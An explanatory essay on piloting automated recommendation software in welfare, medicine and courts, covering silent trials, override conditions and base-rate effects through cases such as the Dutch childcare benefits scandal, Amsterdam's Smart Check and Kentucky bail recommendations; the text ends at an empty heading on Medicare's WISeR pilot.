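# Reversible pilots for automated recommendations: staged rollout, override logs and outcome records

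## What is a reversible pilot, and why begin with recommendations that people can reject?

A reversible pilot is a limited live test of software that recommends what to do about a person. Staff can reject any recommendation, and the organisation can withdraw the whole system. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and insurers use such software for decisions where mistakes differ greatly in how much damage they do and how much of it can be repaired. The pilot lets them find out whether the software helps before they depend on it.

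A *recommendation* here means output that proposes a decision about a case. This includes a risk score with a cut-off, because the office's rule links the score to a decision. A judge deciding on bail (release before trial) may see a score for the chance that the defendant will miss court, and the software proposes detention above a set level. A child-protection worker taking a call about a family may see a prompt to open an investigation. A benefits office may receive a list of claims to check for fraud, and a doctor may receive a suggestion to prescribe or refer. In each case a person, the *decision-maker*, has the authority to accept or refuse. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes an equally broad scope for federal rules, including software that only supports a decision as well as software that makes one.

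An *override* is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, wholly or in part. For example, a judge might release a defendant despite a recommendation to detain them, or a doctor might prescribe the suggested drug at half the recommended dose.

An *irreversible decision* is one whose harm no later correction can fully repair. A court that frees a wrongly detained defendant cannot give back the weeks spent in jail, and probably cannot restore a job lost during that time. A surgeon who removes a healthy organ cannot put it back. Failing to act can be just as irreversible, as when a child-protection office leaves a child in a dangerous home or a doctor fails to refer a patient whose tumour is still small, so doing less is not always the cautious choice.

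Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes between how far an action's effects would fade by themselves once the action stopped and how far someone could undo them by trying. Canada uses a similar scale in its regulation. In an earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which scores government projects to determine what precautions they need, the lowest level described decisions with reversible and brief effects, and the highest described decisions with irreversible and perpetual ones.

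### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Events in the Netherlands suggest that paying arrears may not undo the harm of wrongly stopping a benefit. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a model that scored childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud, and it gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*. A civil servant had to review each flagged person but received no information about why the score was high. The authorities suspended the benefits of parents whom the system selected and pursued them for repayment. Debts, evictions and divorces followed. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

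The affair became public in 2018, and two years later the cabinet decided to compensate the victims. The state could at least give back money, but it did this badly too. NL Times (2026) reports in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* that about 44,000 people received compensation and that, according to the newspaper NRC's sources, at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The dispute is over whether the tax office had written to these parents before it stopped their payments. Records of the letters existed, but NRC's sources say that successive state secretaries blocked their use. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but said that a well-founded number would require reassessing every file. Many real victims were still waiting. In September 2026, one foundation was completing about 300 claims for additional compensation a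 month and needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026).

Courts had also taken children from affected families, though counts differ. Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) gives 2,090 from the national statistics agency and 3,058 from the justice department. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) puts the number since 2005 above 3,500 and estimates that 5% have returned. EenVandaag, a current-affairs programme, followed two sisters who each spent more than ten years in foster care, one of them from the age of three months. Their parents eventually regained legal authority over them, but the girls did not go home at once because they had built a life with the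 foster family.

It is harder to say how many of these removals the repayment demands caused. The Hamer committee, which investigated the removals, concluded that none of the children it studied would have gone into care if someone had dealt earlier with the effects of the accusations. But the committee relied on conversations with 35 children and 61 parents who had volunteered, according to Dutch News, and volunteers may not resemble other affected families. In *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025), the Dutch government accepted that the demands led to debt and stress, that youth services overlooked the financial cause, and that this resulted in care orders that might have been preventable. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother whom the state had already compensated. The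 court called the case exceptional and did not yet have enough information to establish the damage, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

The software was one of several causes. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blames unlawful uses of data and risk scores, but also laws that treated small mistakes as fraud, budget rules that rewarded clawbacks, and administrative courts that failed to protect people. A pilot of the risk model on a few hundred claims could have shown whom the model was flagging and how many of them had done nothing wrong, though it could not have fixed those laws.

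### What a pilot keeps reversible

"Reversible" can describe a single decision, the use of a system, or the organisation that uses it, and an office can have one kind of reversibility without the others. It can repay a benefit that was wrongly stopped while the software that flagged the claim keeps flagging similar ones. It can switch the software off in an afternoon, but that does not return children already placed in foster care. Switching the software off may also no longer be practical, because the office has dismissed the people who used to do the work or because the remaining staff are out of practice at judging cases without it.

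In a reversible pilot, an organisation tests a system while keeping the ability to withdraw it and work without it. The organisation keeps its old procedure running, retains enough staff to operate it, and avoids contracts or data arrangements that would make leaving expensive. These steps do not make individual decisions reversible. If a judge detains a defendant on bad advice during the pilot, the defendant cannot get back the weeks spent in jail. But the judge may reject bad advice before it takes effect, and a small pilot exposes few people to that risk while the quality of the advice is still unknown.

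### The stages

The organisation first tests the software on closed files, comparing its output with what happened to the people in them. This costs little, affects nobody and exposes plainly bad systems. But old files are tidier than live ones, because staff have often completed or corrected them after the decision, and conditions may have changed since.

In a silent trial, the software then runs on live cases, but decision-makers don't see its output. This also tests whether the software works with data as they arrive, including gaps and errors, still without affecting anyone's case.

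Neither of these can show how people will respond to the advice. The advisory stage can, because decision-makers see the recommendation and remain free to reject it. A doctor may trust the software too much, ignore it, or accept it for simple cases and overrule it for hard ones, and the effect on patients depends on which of these happens. Because this is also the first stage at which the software can harm someone, it starts with few cases, and the organisation writes down in advance the conditions under which it will stop.

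Extending the advice to more offices and more kinds of case adds evidence on errors too rare to appear in a small test, and on places unlike the first one. It also makes withdrawal harder with every month, as staffing and budgets adjust to the software. The organisation therefore needs to get good answers from the advisory stage before expanding use, and to keep collecting records afterwards.

### Why the power to reject is not yet a safeguard

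Having a person check every recommendation does not guarantee that the advisory stage is safe, because reviewers can miss wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software issues 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 200 errors and leaves 300. They also reject 2% of the 9,500 right ones. If there are only two options, such as detain or release, each of those rejections produces a wrong decision, which adds 190 errors. The total is then 490 errors, ten fewer than if people had accepted every recommendation.

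These reviewers are twenty times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. But right recommendations are so much more common that mistakenly rejecting even 2% of them cancels nearly all the gain from catching wrong ones. If the reviewers rejected 3% instead, 585 errors would remain and the review would do net harm.

In general, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right ones that they mistakenly reject. The share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, which is smaller than *e* only if *f* is below *ce*/(1 − *e*). With the numbers above, the limit for *f* is about 2.1%. The limit falls as the software improves. If only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, and reviewers still caught 40% of those, the limit would be about 0.4%.

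The sum treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. If the 200 errors that reviewers catch would have put innocent people in jail, and the 190 they introduce only delay some paperwork, the review is well worth having. If the harms are reversed, it does more harm than good. Review also changes who is harmed, since 190 people now suffer a wrong decision that the software would have spared them. Human review therefore can't be counted as a safeguard until someone has measured both how often reviewers correct errors and how often they introduce them. A count of overrides is not enough, because this office would count 390 without knowing that 200 of them were improvements.

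### What it is worth to find out first

If review may add so little protection, the case for starting with recommendations that people can reject has to rest largely on what the organisation learns while it can still turn back. To put a value on that learning, take a second invented example in which adopting a system is worth +100 units of benefit if the system is good and −200 if it is bad, and the chance that it is good is 0.6. Committing to it now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 on average, so an office that had to choose today between full adoption and nothing should choose nothing. Now suppose that a pilot would reveal whether the system is good, at a loss of 5 units. The office would then adopt the system only if it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 on average.

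Economists call the idea behind this gain *quasi-option value*. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced it for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest. Because a government cannot undo clearing the forest, it may gain by waiting to learn how valuable the forest is before choosing. The chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the two immediate commitments. In the pilot example, the better immediate commitment is to do nothing, which is worth 0, and the chance to learn before deciding is worth 60, so the office should pay up to 60 for such a pilot.

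The pilot has the advantage even when the software is probably good. If that chance is 0.9, committing now is worth 70 and the pilot 85. On these payoffs, the pilot beats both alternatives whenever the chance is between 0.05 and 0.975. Outside that range, the office already knows enough to decide, and running the pilot is worth less than deciding now. Going ahead at once can still be right, and Fisher and Hanemann, who defended the concept in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), stress that Arrow and Fisher never ruled out irreversible action.

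The example overstates the pilot's value in some respects. Real pilots give uncertain results. If this one approved a good system 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, its value would drop from 55 to 33. Delay also does harm, since people whom a good system would have helped go without it in the meantime. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids wasted spending but lets irreversible warming continue. And the pilot gains nothing if its result cannot change the decision. An office that will adopt the system whatever the pilot finds, because it has already signed the contract or let its staff go, ends up with −25, which is the −20 from immediate commitment minus the 5 it spent on the test.

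A pilot also differs from a forest in how people learn from it. Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge would arrive with time, whether or not anyone cut down a tree. But some knowledge comes only from acting, and Fisher and Hanemann concede to a critic, the economist A. Myrick Freeman, that this strengthens the case for some irreversible development. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company must drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is any. They doubt that this case is typical. In many decisions to which economists have applied quasi-option value, the main uncertainty is about the environmental costs of development or the benefits of preservation. Separate research can usually resolve that uncertainty, as when biologists study the medicinal properties of native plants while the land stays as it is. Where only development yields the information, the right amount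 of development depends on how quickly the information gained from each further step declines.

An organisation can learn much about the accuracy of recommendation software from past cases and a silent trial, which expose nobody to the advice, so there is little excuse for learning it on live decisions. But it can learn how judges or doctors respond to the advice only by giving it to them. That is a reason for some live use, on no more cases than are needed to find out.

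## What can be learned before a recommendation affects anyone?

During a silent trial, the organisation runs the software on live cases and stores the scores where decision-makers cannot see them. Weeks or months later, someone compares the scores with what happened to the people concerned, or with the judgement of experts who reviewed the same files.

Hiding the output protects people from bad advice and makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose a hospital system warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, a doctor sees the warning and treats the patient, and nothing bad happens. The warning looks like a false alarm, although it may have saved the patient. In a silent trial the doctor never sees the warning, so the software cannot change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. The drawback is that doctors cannot act on correct warnings either.

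### A silent trial in a children's hospital

A trial at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows how much a test on old files can miss. Infants with hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling caused by poor drainage, typically have an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some also undergo painful tests. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model meant to identify from the scans which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the old scans, the model reached an AUROC of 0.90. This means it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, compared with 50% (an AUROC of 0.5) for guessing.

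From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on scans from current clinic visits, while the clinical team treated the infants without seeing the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen, the model marked all 523 kidneys as obstructed, though only 136 were. If doctors had been using the predictions, the errors would have pointed them towards surgery on the other 387 kidneys.

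The main fault was the file format. The old scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and when the researchers saved the new scans as JPEGs, the AUROC on the same cases rose to about 0.85. Testing on the old scans could not have exposed this fault, because they were all JPEGs. The researchers had first suspected a change in the patients, since the new infants were younger (35 weeks old on average, against 61) and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. After finding the format fault, they retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys from new clinic visits, where it reached an AUROC of 0.91.

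An organisation can also use a silent trial to choose a cut-off, by testing every possible one on the same stored scores and counting the cases each would miss and the false alarms it would raise. The Toronto clinicians considered a missed obstruction especially harmful, so they wanted a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that the model should catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. The researchers set the cut-off on earlier data to meet that target. In the second silent trial, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of the unobstructed ones. The cut-off was therefore lower than the 90% target required, and raising it would have spared some infants a false alarm.

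The researchers also checked whether the model worked equally well regardless of the child's sex, the affected side, the make of ultrasound machine and the family's postal code. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys, but some groups had few cases. Only six of the obstructed kidneys in the second trial belonged to girls. The model detected all six, but a model that detects only 70% of girls' obstructions would still detect all six about 12% of the time. To measure performance in a small group, an organisation has to run the silent trial long enough to collect enough cases from that group.

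The results of even a long trial depend on what the researchers count as the right answer. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and they acknowledge that this partly reflects the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. A model can therefore do well by reproducing surgeons' habits, including any habit of operating too often. Independent expert review can partly correct for this if the experts do not share those habits.

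### What published silent trials have measured

Besides assessing accuracy, the Toronto team timed the software, which produced a prediction in less than a minute. They also asked families about it. Of the 44 who answered, 68% supported the use of AI in their care, and some of the others feared it would replace their contact with the doctor.

Published trials cover such questions less often. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria for a silent trial. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the software's output against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little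 about how staff would work with the software or the views of the people affected. Tikhomirov said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

The 75 articles probably overstate how well software performs in silent trials, because hospitals have little reason to write up products they tested and dropped. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review who used to work at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial there an "algorithm graveyard".

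McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. A hospital could also use a silent trial to check data security, fairness among its own patients, and whether the output would arrive at a useful point in the working day. McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational AI Trials, an international group trying to write the missing guidance. According to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), the group planned to study current practice through the literature and interviews, survey experts, and then produce practical materials for hospitals and patients. McCradden would eventually like silent trials to be mandatory.

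In February 2026 there were still no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to Adelaide University. A later review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, describes their methods as variable and not yet standardised. For now, readers can therefore conclude little from a report that software "passed a silent trial" unless they know what the trial measured.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications shows what can go wrong when a model moves from a test that affects no one to live use. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the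 Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigated, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each item of information, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 of these items, called *features*, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. The model recommended an investigation when the score was above 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*,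 an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The training data therefore contained a much higher share of suspicious-looking cases than the population the model would have to screen.

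Some of the people the model would affect opposed it from the start. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, recommended that the city abandon the project. It argued that because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, processing every applicant's data was disproportionate. The city went ahead but dropped age and some other features in response.

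### The pre-pilot and the choice of a fairness measure

Before using Smart Check on anyone, the city ran it on applications received between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This resembled a silent trial, except that the city apparently ran the model on past applications in May 2022 rather than on new ones as they arrived.

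The method was better at finding false alarms than at finding missed cases. Lighthouse Reports counts an unflagged application as correctly passed if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it. An error that both the model and the caseworker missed would count as a success. To find such errors, the experts would have had to reinvestigate a sample of the unflagged applications too.

The pre-pilot revealed that the model was biased against migrants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, though their overall bias was smaller.

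These comparisons depend on which measure one chooses. Lighthouse Reports gives the following figures for the original model, where a "sound" application is one that did not warrant an investigation:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applications that were sound (*false discovery rate*) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
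| Wrongly flagged applications as a share of the whole group (*false positive share*) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications that the model flagged (*false positive rate*) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because its flags against them were more often mistaken, but it treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the other measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it considered wrongful investigations a burden that groups should bear equally.

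It could not have equalised every measure. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group whose applications are sound. The data behind the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications. Because those percentages differ, equal false positive rates produce unequal false positive shares unless there are no false positives at all. So the city had to decide which inequality mattered most, and a silent trial could not settle that.

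To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data so that past cases no longer had equal influence on the model. Among cases worth investigating, those of people with a Western nationality counted more and those of people with a non-Western nationality counted less. The city did the reverse among the sound cases. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data, which made the model rely less on features correlated with nationality.

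On the city's test data, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of groups such as migrant women.

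The city then apparently put the reweighted model into live use without first running it on new applications with its output hidden. The Toronto team had run this kind of test after changing their model. In Amsterdam, it might have revealed the later problems before they could do harm.

### The live pilot

Sources give different dates for the live pilot. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal article that draws on the city's evaluation documents, gives April to August.

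Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Applicants could refuse to have the model process their data, but none did. A staff member checked each flagged application using a list of six questions designed to keep staff from simply accepting the model's flag. If the application still looked doubtful, a second employee investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

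The bias had now reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, which had the city run its tests and return only totals, the number of investigations also rose, but each investigation was about as likely to find something as under the old process. The city's own evaluation was more positive. Çapkurt reports that it found the model more effective than manual selection, and a project account on openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, mentions fewer false positives.

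This disagreement is hard to settle because the pilot had no comparison group. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications at the same time, but the register describes staff checking applications that the model had already flagged. Those checks don't show which applications staff would have picked out unaided.

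Comparing Smart Check with caseworkers therefore means using the caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when conditions may have been different. People who applied in the summer of 2023 may have had more complicated finances than those who applied in 2021, or the new checklist may have led staff to judge doubtful files differently. Either could raise the number of investigations or change the share that found something, and the pilot's figures cannot separate these effects from the model's. The city could have made the comparison by leaving some applications to caseworkers during the same months, or by asking caseworkers to record a judgement on each application before seeing the flag.

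The same gap affects the findings on bias. In the pilot, Smart Check was harder on women and Dutch nationals, as caseworkers had been in the earlier data. Without caseworkers' results from 2023, nobody can tell whether the model was any better or worse than the process it replaced.

Chance may also have contributed. In an invented example, 1,600 people apply, half of them women, and the model wrongly flags 132 women and 108 men. Women are then 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in eleven even if the model treated the sexes identically. This is consistent with the description on openresearch.amsterdam of the bias analysis as inconclusive. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias but could not reliably measure a moderate one.

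In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The project team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The council backed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Çapkurt objects to the alderman's reasoning because nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and thinks the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Both have a point, but neither objection shows that the city should have continued the pilot unchanged. Without a comparison group, more months would have added applications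 but left the results just as ambiguous. A better case could be made for returning to a silent trial, in which caseworkers screen every application and the model scores the same ones without the caseworkers seeing its scores.

### How a change in base rate ruins precision

The rise in investigations may be due to differences between the training data and ordinary applications. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly positive, which here means applications that warrant an investigation. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. When the base rate falls, a model can lose most of its precision even if it tells cases apart as well as before.

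A hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 flags 70% of the positive cases and 30% of the others. In a test on 1,000 applications, half of them positive, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly, so its precision is 350 out of 500, or 70%. When the office uses it on 1,000 ordinary applications, of which 7% are positive, it flags 49 of the 70 positive ones and 279 of the other 930. Its precision falls to 49 out of 328, or about 15%.

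With base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, precision is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Both calculations use the same *s* and *f*, so the model has not changed, but there are far more sound applications that it could wrongly flag. An office that used to flag 7% of applications by hand would now flag 33%, and most of the additional investigations would find nothing.

AUROC does not reflect this, because it compares positive cases with negative ones regardless of how many there are of each. In the Toronto trials, AUROC rose from 0.85 in the corrected result of the first silent trial to 0.91 in the second, and the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model flagged fell from 68% to 46%. Both changes are improvements, but precision fell from about 34% to 20% because only 11% of the kidneys in the second trial were obstructed, compared with 26% in the first. A silent trial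 that reports only AUROC, as many seem to, can miss the figure that determines how many people will face a needless investigation or test.

An office can respond by raising the cut-off. Suppose a higher cut-off reduces the invented model's sensitivity to 0.4 and its false positive rate to 0.03. On the 1,000 ordinary applications, the model would flag 28 correctly and 28 wrongly. Precision would recover to 50%, but the office would miss 42 of the 70 positive cases. A silent trial on all incoming applications, not only suspicious ones, lets the office see this trade-off before it commits to a cut-off.

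It is uncertain whether this happened in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports calls the decline in performance "difficult to attribute". It suspects that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, partly because of the high share of investigation-worthy cases in the training data, and says that the city could easily have raised it. The 7% in the example is the share of applications that caseworkers used to flag, and the true share that warranted investigation may have been higher or lower. A lower base rate also does not by itself explain why the bias changed direction.

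### What hidden output cannot show

A silent trial leaves out people's reactions to the advice. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials in medicine as a way to choose and check a model before a trial that measures the effect on patients.

Those reactions can even change how accurate the software appears to be. Çapkurt describes interviews by the consultancy PwC with Dutch officials who had reviewed childcare benefit claims flagged by the tax authorities' risk model. The officials said they had possibly searched the parents' documents with extra care, to confirm the score. Reviewers who search flagged files harder will find more mistakes in them, including small ones they would have overlooked in other files, and the model will seem to have been right. In a silent trial of that model, officials would have reviewed the same claims without knowing the scores, so nobody would have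 discovered this effect until the scores went live.

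## What makes a recommendation one that people can in fact reject?

In the advisory stage, the organisation relies on decision-makers to reject bad recommendations, but a "reject" button does not guarantee that they can. A clerk may lack the authority to use it, have only two minutes for each file, or know that a bad outcome will get them into trouble if they rejected the recommendation but not if they accepted it. Staff in such an office might accept 98% of recommendations however good or bad the software was. The pilot would then expose people to the software's mistakes, while the organisation would learn almost nothing about the software's quality.

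### The conditions for a real choice

The person who sees the recommendation needs the authority to change the outcome. If a caseworker can object but only a supervisor can approve a departure from the recommendation, the supervisor is the decision-maker, and a real chance of rejection depends on the supervisor reading the file. This authority can also be missing when one office makes a finding and another has to act on it but can't reopen it.

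Decision-makers also need time and information. A reviewer who receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper judgement takes ten minutes, the reviewer can make only 48 and has no time for the other 152. The Dutch civil servants who reviewed flagged childcare benefit claims did not learn why a score was high, so they had little to disagree with. An explanation of the score helps, but reviewers improve on software mainly when they have information it lacks, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. Reviewers who see only the data the software used can catch obvious errors but will seldom have good grounds to overrule a borderline recommendation.

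Accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort. If staff can accept with one click but must write a justification to reject, a tired clerk in doubt will accept. The organisation has good reasons to want the justification, so it should keep that requirement and ask for a short reason for acceptances too. It can also have staff record their own judgement before the recommendation appears. That slows down every case, so a busy office might do it only for a random sample.

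Staff should neither gain nor lose by accepting or rejecting a recommendation. A bonus for agreeing with the software plainly breaks this rule, and so does a target for the number of claims refused. An audit breaks it less visibly if managers check only the cases in which staff overruled the software, because staff who accept every recommendation never have to explain themselves. Managers can avoid this by checking the same proportion of acceptances and rejections.

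A delay before the decision takes effect gives a colleague, or the person concerned, a chance to spot a mistake before it does damage. This works only if the person concerned is no worse off in the meantime. A benefits office can keep paying a family while a second employee checks a proposed suspension. If it stops the payments first and checks afterwards, the delay prolongs the harm. Some decisions, such as whether to send a patient with chest pain to hospital, can't wait, so staff can rely only on the other conditions.

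An organisation can test whether these conditions hold before it trusts the result. It can secretly add a few invented files with recommendations it knows are wrong, then count how many of those recommendations staff reject. A low count would show that there is a problem, but not which condition had failed.

### How a recommendation becomes a default

A recommendation can become a default, the option that takes effect unless someone acts against it, even where everybody is free to reject it. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept advice with too little scrutiny because a machine produced it. People may also examine the advice carefully, disagree with it, and follow it anyway because overruling it is risky for them.

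*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this deliberate kind of deference using a judge who must either release or detain a defendant. Detaining someone who would have behaved well does harm *a*, and releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime does harm *b*. If the judge puts the chance that release goes wrong at *p*, releasing does expected harm *pb* and detaining does (1 − *p*)*a*. The judge should release whenever *p* is no higher than *a*/(*a* + *b*). For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the threshold is 25%.

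The model then adds penalties that only the judge bears. A judge who releases against advice to detain faces a penalty *x* if the release goes wrong, perhaps an audit or a hostile headline. A judge who detains against advice to release faces a penalty *y* if the defendant would have behaved well. Advice to detain lowers the threshold to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *x*), and advice to release raises it to (*a* + *y*)/(*a* + *b* + *y*). If *x* is 2 and *y* is 1, the thresholds are about 17% and 40%. If the judge puts a defendant's risk between those figures, the judge will follow whichever recommendation the software gives.

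For a defendant at 20% risk, release has an expected harm of 0.6 and detention 0.8, so release is better. But once the software has recommended detention, the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.2 × 5 = 1, more than the 0.8 from detaining, so the judge detains. The 20% already includes what the judge learned from the recommendation, so the judge isn't deferring to better information, and the courtroom knowledge that made it worth having a judge goes unused.

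In practice *x* is probably larger than *y*. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Advice to detain may therefore be harder to reject than advice to release.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if judges face personal consequences for overruling a recommendation to detain, the designer should issue that recommendation less often. The designer can also let the software give no recommendation in borderline cases, which loses some information but leaves judges free to use their own. Both remedies are theoretical results, and to apply them well a designer would need some idea of how serious the consequences are. It may be simpler to reduce the consequences directly, for instance by promising that the organisation will answer for any override made in good faith.

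### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A natural experiment in Kentucky provides evidence that recommendations influence real judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already see whether software rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail (a sum that defendants must post to get out of jail) for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation did not change, so the policy separated the recommendation from the information behind it. High-risk cases got no such recommendation and could serve as a comparison group.

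Lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by 50%. The recommendation caused only part of this rise, because the same policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already used the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. If judges treat similar defendants on either side of it differently, they must be using the level. Albright compared the size of this difference before and after the policy and estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases where they hadn't, the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the high-risk cut-off.

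Albright also examined people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about them from a "low" rating, yet the share who got lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with its designers. In the invented example above, if advice to release cut the harm to the judge from a bad release from 3 to 1.5, the threshold for release would rise from 25% to 40%, even without any penalty for overruling the advice. The results fit this account but don't prove it, since court records don't contain judges' motives. Some judges may have taken the policy to show what the state expected of them.

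A high acceptance rate in a pilot is weak evidence of good advice, since judges in Kentucky accepted more leniency without learning anything new about the defendants. Someone who thinks the state demanded money bail too often would still welcome that change. Showing the risk score without a recommendation might preserve more independent judgement, although McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people may read a high score as a recommendation anyway.

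### Medicare's WISeR pilot

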